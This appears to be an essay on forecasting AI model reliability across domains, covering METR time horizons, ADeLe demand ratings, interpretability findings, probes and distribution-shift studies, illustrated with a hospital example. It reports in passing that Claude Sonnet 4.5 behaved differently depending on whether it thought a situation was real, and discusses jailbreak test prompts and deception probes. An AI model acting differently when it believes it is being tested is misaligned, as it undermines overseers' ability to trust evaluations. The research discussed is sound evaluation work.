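METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a more concrete measure called the 50 per cent time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first measured this on software and research tasks lasting from one second to 16 hours. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

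Nearly all of those tasks were about computing, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of work. Horizons in other domains also grew exponentially, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but their lengths differ by orders of magnitude, according to a later METR note (2026).

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives an example from when the best models could do software tasks that take people about an hour. On OSWorld, a set of simple tasks such as changing a setting through menus, people succeeded about 73 per cent of the time and typically took under two minutes, while the best models succeeded slightly over 40 per cent of the time. Yet the same generation of models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Models have improved a great deal since, but the example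 shows why different kinds of tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty for models.

The growth in models' time horizons seems to be more general across domains than the horizons themselves. Similarly, different fluids near their critical points share an exponent but not a critical temperature. Somebody who already knew a model's horizon for summarising patient notes could reasonably expect it to lengthen quickly in later models, but they couldn't have worked out that horizon from software tasks. A summary that takes a nurse ten minutes might be well within the model's ability or beyond it.

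The horizon is also imprecise in the domain where METR measured it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR adds that the comparison is with someone who lacks background knowledge of the job, such as a new hire. A nurse who has looked after a patient for a week knows things that aren't in the notes, and a time horizon doesn't measure how much worse the model will perform without that knowledge.

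### Rating what a task demands

Loss, the Epoch index and the time horizon each describe a model with a single number. Zhou and colleagues score each model on 18 scales and rate every task on the same scales. They call their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

Each scale has a written rubric that defines what a question must require to reach each level, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding language, and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, with levels running roughly from primary school to graduate study. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill. An unusual question is harder because a model may have memorised a common one. Ten easy additions, all of which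 must be right, are harder than one but need no better arithmetic. A separate rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

A question can be high on one scale and zero on another. For instance, a puzzle about what follows if all A are B and no C are D might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people. GPT-4o, a language model, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

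To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. A failure is then less likely to be due to something else. They calculate how often the model succeeds at each level and fit a logistic curve, and the ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on about 3,800 questions. If a is the ability and d is the demand, the simplest version of the curve is

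$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - d)}}$$

| Natural science demanded | Predicted success for an ability of 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Level 2 | 91% |
| Level 3 | 79% |
| Level 4 | 57% |
| Level 5 | 33% |

The fitted curves can be steeper or flatter than this, so an ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that the model reliably answers questions at level 4.

The model got 62 per cent of these questions right, but this figure depends on how many questions there are at each level. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the 699 questions at level 5 another 500 times would lower the model's average to below 40 per cent. Its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

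The scales can also explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason got 90.5 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, and 13.3 per cent on another, OlymMATH Hard. Its quantitative reasoning ability is 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands about 2, while OlymMATH Hard demands around 4 or 5 on several scales. A third benchmark, GPQA, requires less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH, but the model did slightly worse on GPQA because it also requires knowledge of natural and applied science. People who disagree about whether language models can reason may therefore each be right about the questions they used.

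This is a general theory at the level Simon and colleagues call psychology, and it makes a testable prediction that success should fall as a demand rises. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions on which one demand was at least as high as any other, and found this pattern for every scale except spatial reasoning. They acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully cover navigation.

### Forecasting success on new tasks

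Most real tasks make several demands at once, so a forecast has to combine the scales. In Zhou and colleagues' simplest illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

Turning this into a probability is harder. One formula in the supplement applies the logistic curve to each scale and takes the geometric mean of the results, which can hide a weakness that would make the model fail. Ignoring guessing, suppose the curve gives a model a 95 per cent chance on 17 of the demands and a 5 per cent chance on the last. The geometric mean is 81 per cent, although the model almost certainly lacks something the task needs. The formula ranked questions fairly well, but its probabilities were often quite inaccurate.

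For their main results, Zhou and colleagues instead used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the demand ratings. They trained a separate forest for each model on thousands of its recorded successes and failures. Each forest learns directly which combinations of demands lead to failure, so the best forecasts don't use the model's 18 abilities. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the ability profile as a way to predict how models will do "on any tasks", which goes well beyond the evidence.

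The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 63 tasks. They compared the forest with a smaller Llama model trained to read each question and predict success, and with another forest that used only lists of numbers representing the words in the question. For a harder test, they left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training. Each score in the table is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, as would always predicting the model's average accuracy.

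| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, amount of work and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The question's text, read by a Llama model | about 0.84 | 0.79 | lower than with the ratings |
| Numbers representing the words | – | 0.74 | lower than with the ratings |

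The ratings helped most when the questions were unfamiliar. The forecast probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's secondary authors, describes this accuracy as the larger advantage. In the preprint's out-of-distribution results, the gap was about 2 points for the forest and 7.5 for the Llama model, while the forest's advantage in ranking questions was small.

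Zhou and colleagues found that six ratings predicted performance on new benchmarks almost as well as 19 did, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a general theory. But they chose the six after seeing results from all the benchmarks, so the comparison probably overstates how well the six predict. They also found that different ratings mattered most for different families of models.

On new benchmarks, using only the three ratings that don't measure any skill gives more than half of the full set's improvement over chance. Much of the predictive power therefore comes from how people write tests, for example whether a question is multiple-choice. The hospital's letters aren't multiple-choice, so that part of the predictive power may not carry over to them.

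Better ratings can't remove all of the remaining error, because many models give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and a small change in wording can change an answer without changing any of the question's demands.

### How new the new tasks were

The predictor had never seen the held-out benchmarks, but they weren't a random sample of the things people ask models to do. All 20 came from nine research papers, and some were closely related. MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA, for example, are all meant to test reasoning about when events happened, and a predictor might have trained on two of them before being tested on the third.

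Zhou and colleagues also left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, to make grading reliable. Discharge summaries are long and can be written in several valid ways. They then removed questions that GPT-4o rated as badly flawed, and about 12 per cent of the remaining questions because two language models did not confidently agree on how to grade GPT-4o's answers. These are sensible ways to build a clean test, but the hospital will still have ambiguous cases.

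Zhou and colleagues think the forecasts got worse on new benchmarks partly because the training questions didn't cover enough combinations of demands. They expect that better coverage would make forecasts for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones. Nobody has tested this yet, but if they are right, the hospital could check whether the forecasts are likely to hold for its letters. It could have the letters rated on the 18 scales and see whether the predictor had trained on questions with similar ratings. This is more practical than comparing the letters with everything in the model's training data. It would work only if the scales capture what makes the letters hard, and none of the scales was designed with local abbreviations or half-finished tables in mind.

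The ratings depend on GPT-4o. Five people also rated samples of the questions, three to each question, and discussed any wide differences. The ratings they settled on matched GPT-4o's with an average score of 0.86 on an agreement index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. But all five co-wrote the study, so it would be useful to see whether outsiders read the rubrics the same way.

The meaning of the levels is also unclear. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues wanted about one person in a thousand to be able to answer a level 4 question. Yet they suggest level 4 for a well-known puzzle that most five-year-olds can answer. In the puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and someone has to say where Sally will look. The levels may still order questions sensibly, but they don't yet measure difficulty for people as the rule implies, and the researchers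 say proper calibration is future work.

They present a model's abilities as independent of the other models and questions in the test. This is true of the other models, which is a real advantage over factor analysis, but less true of the questions. In their supplement, they concede that the curve for one scale depends on how the demands are correlated in the questions they chose.

The 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the scales already did not go high enough to measure the best of them. Few questions were above level 5, and the strongest models still answered a good share of those at level 5. To complete each curve, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the weight in the fit. Estimates of ability above level 5 are therefore largely guesswork. When the predictor was trained on all 15 models, its ranking score on new benchmarks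 was 0.80 for GPT-4o but 0.67 for OpenAI's o1, which had the highest accuracy and was the hardest to predict. Current models are far stronger than o1, so forecasting their failures would require much harder questions.

### Ability and inclination

All these measures concern what a model can do when asked a question, but they don't predict what it will choose to do. A model that can recognise a dangerous drug combination might still leave it out of a summary because nobody asked about it, or because the doctor seemed sure of the prescription.

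*Recent progress on the science of evaluations* calls such tendencies propensities and says that the group plans to measure them too, including deception and the pursuit of goals. The post also acknowledges that the approach assumes a universal set of cognitive abilities that existing research covers well. Propensities may be harder to put on a scale. A question about drugs is equally difficult whoever asks it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior depended partly on whether it thought the situation was real. A scale for honesty would have to rate the situation as the model understands it, which the text of a question may not reveal.

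## Whether an explanation found in one domain holds in another

Even within a single model, an explanation found on one kind of input may not hold on another. Most explanations of a network's internal parts are based on one kind of input, such as sentences built from a template, but users will give the model many other kinds. The parameters stay the same across inputs, but different parts of the network may matter, or the same parts may do different things.

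In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined whether single neurons in the language model BERT stand for concepts. They ran hundreds of thousands of sentences through the model and looked at the ten that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An explanation based only on the Quora questions would have been clear and supported by good examples, but it would have failed on Wikipedia. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the study against mechanistic explanations.

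Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14 per cent of sets chosen at random. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Arbitrary combinations of neurons seemed just as meaningful as single neurons.

A list of top examples shows only which inputs in a particular dataset score highest. Someone who ranked everyone in a primary school by height would find teachers at the top, and might conclude that the measurement detects teachers. At a basketball club, it would seem to detect athletes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space, so each has its own top examples. Sentences close together in that space also tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten in almost any direction will have something in common.

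They also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. This happened for 27 per cent of word-neuron pairs in novels and 23 per cent in a set of Wikipedia passages, but only about 6 per cent showed a trend in the same direction in both. If the two datasets were unrelated, about 3 per cent would do so by chance. Some neurons therefore seem to track the same thing in both datasets, but most of the patterns appeared in only one.

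Drawing examples from several kinds of text makes a consistent pattern in a neuron's responses more meaningful. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this, but acknowledges that the pattern could still be an illusion if the neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text. Even the most varied examples don't show what the rest of the network does with a neuron's output. To find that out, researchers have to change the neuron's activity and see what happens.

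### The same parts, a different algorithm

Researchers who study circuits run experiments of this kind. One of the circuits they know best is the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Gao compared with his own group's. Its discoverers described it as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the remaining name. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the algorithm outputs "Mary".

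Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the algorithm on sentences where it should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle, so that both names appeared twice and the algorithm would discard both. In another version, Mary appeared three times.

To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average, then compare the circuit's output with the full model's. Here they measured the logarithm of the ratio between the right name's probability and the other name's. The circuit's faithfulness is its value on this measure divided by the full model's, and should be close to 1.

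| Times Mary appears | Full model's preference for Mary | Original circuit's preference for Mary | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

When "Mary" appeared twice in the sentence, the full model still gave that name about eight times the probability of "John". When it appeared three times, the ratio fell to about three and a half. The circuit alone did much better than the model it was supposed to explain, which counts against the explanation.

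The test itself caused this. The original circuit has connections that signal that John is repeated but none that do so for Mary, because she appeared only once in the sentences researchers used to find the circuit. With everything else disconnected, the circuit could mark only John as a duplicate, and John was always the wrong answer. In the full model, the signals about both names compete.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the full model uses on the new sentences. They found all 26 original attention heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 new connections for the second Mary and another 10 for the third. The old connections make up 92 per cent of the circuit for two Marys and 85 per cent of the circuit for three. The researchers started partly from the old circuit, which may have favoured this result, but they also measured the model's other heads and found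 no reason to add any.

The parts carried over completely, but the three-step algorithm didn't predict what they would do. The model also did better on the two-Mary sentences when the right name came first, which the algorithm doesn't explain. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found subtle differences even between the circuits for the two usual orders of names, which earlier research hadn't distinguished.

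### Using the circuit for another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model also uses the name circuit for a task that looks quite different. They told a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, that a table held, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both.

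Other pairs of tasks share much less. For a task about which year could come after another, 17 to 22 per cent of the circuit's components also appeared in the name or colour circuit. For naming a country's capital, the figure was 25 per cent. These figures include components other than attention heads, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 78 per cent. In the name and colour tasks, the shared heads mostly detect a repeated word or copy an earlier word into the answer. The model uses the repetition to identify which name to ignore in the name task and which object to look for in the colour task.

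Merullo and colleagues also used the name circuit to predict how to correct GPT-2 Medium's errors in the colour task. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. In the name task, three heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. In the colour task, the same three heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colours. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

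The higher accuracy alone is weak evidence, since the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Stronger evidence is that the copying heads further along the circuit paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, even though the researchers had not altered those heads directly.

The overlap was smaller in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though about half of the name task's top heads in XL did similar jobs in both tasks. A count of shared heads can therefore miss a shared method. It can also overstate how similar the methods are, because two tasks may share the parts that produce the answer but work the answer out differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem about its own experiments, in which both tasks end in a yes or no.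 It concludes from the earlier studies that researchers should not assume that a mechanism found in one setting will be reused in another, or that it won't be.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Overlap would be more useful if it predicted how well a model does on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1 per cent of units that most affected the model's answers.

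| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. A value of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their units, whereas two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian, 0.47, could be due to chance.

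The circuit also helped to predict which sums a model would get right, though it predicted failure better than success. A model that barely used its digit circuit on a sum written in words almost always got the sum wrong, while one that did use it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

In one model, the researchers compared the circuit with the model's uncertainty about its next token, which can be measured without identifying a circuit. In English, the two accounted for similar shares of the variation in accuracy, 11 and 12 per cent. In Spanish, uncertainty accounted for 20 per cent and the circuit for 5. The circuit still added a little information beyond uncertainty in all three languages.

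How much two circuits overlap also depends on how many neurons researchers include in each. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, and found a small core of neurons that served all three. As the researchers added less important neurons to each circuit, the overlap eventually fell because those neurons were more specific to one format.

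### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

A probe is much simpler than a circuit: it is a classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to detect some property, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in that activity, including coincidences in the training examples. Many researchers expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar inputs. These probes can use only a few features, each of which should have a meaning, so they should be less likely to learn such coincidences.

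In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes trained to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 also work on prompts from other sources. They trained the probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 3,850 others. Some of the test prompts contained new jailbreaks (wording meant to get the model to comply) or harmless instructions wrapped around harmful text.

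Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those in training. A probe that used one sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the others. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. These results were part of why the team later turned to pragmatic interpretability.

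The failure may be due more to the autoencoders than to meaningful features in general. Ordinary probes also did worse when the researchers trained them on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe succeeds by combining many other concepts.

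Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to a set of five ordinary methods gave no improvement on average, even when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. In eight of the tasks, the researchers also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and ordinary probes usually held up better.

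One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and one feature seemed to do that. It scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers tried the phrase in other languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The automatic description of the feature, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text it was based on, much like the first explanation of neuron 221.

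Another feature distinguished AI-written from human-written text with a score of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and AI-written passages in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. The feature's description helped the researchers notice the problem, and Smith and colleagues also found features useful for this purpose. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the problem with an ordinary probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe repeatedly getting promising results that disappeared once they found a strong ordinary method to compare with.

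Success with harmful requests doesn't show that a probe for truth or deception would transfer as well. Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks include judging whether the answer to a science question is true, but this wasn't among the eight tasks whose inputs they changed. Deception is harder to test than harmfulness or truth. People can usually judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. A probe trained on lies about geography might detect lying, falsehood or something peculiar to geography. A convincing test would need honest mistakes and true but misleading statements, on subjects and in situations absent from the training examples.

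### What an explanation has to get right

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets a stricter standard than matching examples or correct outputs. Its main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and compares the results.

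Suppose there are only two kinds of object, coded 0 and 1. A different algorithm, which adds the four digits and answers yes if the total is even, gives the same answers on all 16 inputs. The two algorithms can disagree if a third kind of object is coded 2. For the pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1), the right answer is no because the first pair differs and the second matches, but the second algorithm answers yes because the total is 4. A perfect score on the original 16 inputs wouldn't show which algorithm a network had learned, so nobody could use it to predict what the network would do with a third kind of object.

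Changing the network's internal activity can show the difference. A network that compares pairs should have some internal state for whether the second pair matches. Forcing that state from "same" to "different" should reverse the answer. A network that kept a running total would have no separate state for the second pair. Geiger and colleagues express the general requirement as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

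An explanation of a network's behavior can propose that the network implements a particular algorithm. To test this, researchers change the network, run it and translate its activity into the algorithm's terms. They then make the corresponding change to the algorithm, run it and compare the results. If the explanation is correct, the results match for every change in the permitted set. Such an explanation has far more empirical content than a description of outputs, because any of those changes could contradict it.

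That content depends on limiting the translation τ, because with complete freedom to choose it, researchers could find almost any algorithm in almost any network. They still need some freedom. In networks trained on the matching task, researchers couldn't find the algorithm's steps in particular groups of neurons, but they could after describing a layer's activity along different directions. Most current research permits only linear translations like this one, and Geiger and colleagues treat the right limit as an open question.

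The standard doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold in another domain. The usual experiments replace activity from one input with activity from another, so they test the algorithm only on activity that the chosen inputs produce. To support a prediction about another domain, researchers would have to keep the same translation and show that replacing activity still has the predicted effects on inputs from that domain. If they fit a new translation for each domain, each explanation is local and gives them no reason to expect a similar one in the next domain.

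Geiger and colleagues also give three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Showing that a probe can separate true from false statements establishes only the first condition. To establish the second, researchers would have to change the activity that the probe reads and check whether the model's answers change as predicted. The third matters because if every error is treated as part of the algorithm, nothing the network does can count as an error. A simpler algorithm that the network follows imperfectly may better predict its behavior in new cases.

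### When a local explanation can state its limits

A local explanation can include a checkable condition that specifies the inputs for which the mechanism works. The explanation of the name algorithm has one, because the algorithm needs a sentence in which only one name is repeated. A description of the "living room" feature also has one if it restricts the feature to English. Readers can't infer such a condition from neuron 221's top examples.

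However, a model can still succeed where the explanation no longer applies. GPT-2 usually chose the right name even when the algorithm would have discarded both. For inputs outside its stated conditions, the explanation gives no reason to expect either success or failure. Predicting failure requires evidence about what happens when the mechanism isn't in use, which de Varda and colleagues collected for arithmetic.

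The hospital's vendor could similarly find the components that the model uses to check doses in complete tables, then measure how much it uses them on the ward's half-finished ones. If the model hardly used them, a pharmacist could check those letters. If it did use them, the hospital would still need to test the model on letters with known answers. Nobody has shown that this works for doses, and de Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the relationship should hold, even for arithmetic. The vendor would also have to know which differences between tables to examine, and the researchers who first described the name circuit hadn't thought to separate their sentences by the order of the names.

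## What each view implies for evaluation across deployment contexts

Nobody can yet determine a model's reliability from its mechanisms, so the hospital will have to test the model and decide how far the results generalize. Much of that decision is about which results it can pool. A clean record on the surgical ward is evidence about the children's ward only if the two wards are alike in some relevant way, and the three views disagree about how alike they are.

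### Adding up clean results

Suppose the hospital checks 200 of the model's summaries on one ward and finds no errors. As with the 120 multiplication problems, it can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below a limit, which for this ward is about 1.5 per cent. It then does the same on each of 19 more wards and again finds no errors.

| Assumption | Limit for each tested ward | Limit for a new ward |
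|---|---|---|
| All wards share one failure rate | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| The wards are unrelated | 1.5% | None |

In the first row, the results count as 4,000 trials of the same thing, so the limit is 20 times lower. Even if the wards differ, 0.075 per cent is a valid limit on the average error rate across the 20 wards. But that average could come from 19 wards with no errors and one where the model gets 1.5 per cent of summaries wrong.

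Partial pooling is a compromise in which statisticians estimate how much the wards differ and let each ward borrow from the others accordingly. If a ward had f errors in n summaries, and the average rate across wards is μ, a simple version of the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{f + m\mu}{n + m}$$

The average carries as much weight as evidence from m summaries. Suppose the average error rate is 1 per cent and one ward had 6 errors in 200 summaries, or 3 per cent.

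| How alike the wards are | m | Estimate for the ward with 6 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 3% |
| Loosely alike | 200 | 2% |
| Very alike | 1,800 | 1.2% |
| Identical | Infinite | 1% |

The data help to determine m. If every ward had the same 1 per cent error rate, nearly all of them would have between 0 and 5 errors in 200 summaries. A wider spread implies real differences between wards and a smaller m. For a new ward, the best guess is 1 per cent whatever m is, but a smaller m makes that guess less certain. Ward rates typically differ from the average by about 0.7 percentage points if m is 200 and about 0.2 if m is 1,800.

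This works only if the new ward resembles the tested ones as much as they resemble each other. Results from 20 wards in one hospital may be of little help in predicting results at a hospital that keeps its records differently. The method also needs some failures. If all 20 wards have clean results, there is no spread to measure, so the data can't show whether m is large or small, and evaluators have to estimate it from a theory.

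The views disagree mainly about how large m is. Someone who believes in general laws expects m to be large for whatever the laws cover. On the persona theory, m should be large for a model's honesty and small for its skill with tables. A defender of domain-specific theories would start with a small m and raise it only when results from several contexts agree.

Testing more summaries on the same wards doesn't make up for testing few wards. If the 20 wards are a random sample and a serious problem would have shown up in 200 summaries, 20 clean results are still compatible with a serious problem on up to about 14 per cent of all wards.

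### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers have measured how well performance carries over to new settings for longer in image classifiers than in language models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to the neural networks of the time. They tested each model on new images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other.

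Older theory had led people to expect a loose relationship. It limits the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of distance between the two sources, so a large distance permits almost any result. Instead, the points lay close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{unfamiliar accuracy}) = a \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a percentage point is harder to gain. Suppose, for example, that a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 90 per cent accuracy on familiar images then gets 78 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and a model with 95 per cent gets 87 per cent.

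For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on a newly collected one accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new set. For satellite photographs taken years after the training images, the equivalent line accounted for 98.4 per cent. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. This general regularity is testable, because a model well above or below the line would contradict it.

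The line has the same limitation as scaling laws, however, because its shape is general but a and b differ for each pair of sources. The hospital could find a and b for its own letters only by testing several models on those letters. After that, it could estimate the next model's accuracy on them from that model's scores elsewhere.

Miller and colleagues also found cases where the relationship didn't hold. In one, models trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals were tested on slides from another, which stained and scanned tissue differently. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove this variation, but training on artificially altered images reduced it a good deal.

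### Why the line fails

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that wrongly labelled training data and irrelevant features can together reverse this relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. To fit a wrongly labelled example, a model has to rely on details unrelated to the right answer, and those details may change in a new setting.

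Average accuracy can also hide groups of unfamiliar examples on which models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the unfamiliar test sets for groups of similar examples and found some in which the positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data disappears. They conclude that this correlation often results from combining unlike examples.

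An invented case shows how this could affect the hospital. Suppose that a tenth of its letters contain half-finished tables.

| | Ordinary letters | Letters with half-finished tables | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Newer model | 90% | 60% | 87% |

The newer model is better on average, but it makes twice as many errors on the letters with half-finished tables. If the hospital looked only at the last column, it would conclude that improvement elsewhere had carried over to its own letters.

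The choice of test sets may have made the line look more general than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular test sets of unfamiliar data leave out the most harmful changes, those that break a spurious correlation. Such a correlation gives a model a shortcut that works in the training data but not in general, such as recognising cows by the grass. If so, good results on these test sets aren't evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

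*ODP-Bench* (2025) also found that methods for forecasting a model's performance on unfamiliar data failed where a strong spurious correlation defined the subgroups. When the subgroups were just different categories of object, five methods ranked performance fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

These results suggest that the line holds only if the shortcuts available in the old data still work in the new data. This is hard to check because somebody has to think of the shortcut first. At the hospital, the model might have learned to treat a drug at the top of a list as one the patient still takes. This shortcut would work until a ward started listing discontinued drugs first.

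### Models that test alike and behave differently

Shortcuts of this kind are a fault in the data, so two models that learned from the same data should share them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which a training procedure is underspecified because it could produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't use the familiar data to tell these models apart, so chance determines which one they get.

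Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary photographs the classifiers had almost the same accuracy, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary photographs was little or no guide to its score on the altered ones.

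Nguyen distinguishes between getting similar numbers again and reaching the same conclusion under different conditions, both of which people call reproducing a result. The 50 classifiers' numbers were almost identical, but anyone who tested only one of them on pixelated photographs might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but one was clearly more trustworthy than the other for the new type. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera,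 so the evidence is limited, but the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

These findings can be reconciled with the line that Miller and colleagues found, because the two studies compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, and the excellent ones usually did better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on familiar photographs, so that accuracy couldn't explain why some did better than others on altered ones. A hospital choosing among three strong models is closer to the situation D'Amour and colleagues studied.

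The experiments are from 2020, and nobody trains 50 copies of a large language model to see how they differ, but more pre-training doesn't clearly solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also took a larger classifier pre-trained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times. The resulting versions scored 86.2 per cent on ordinary photographs, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

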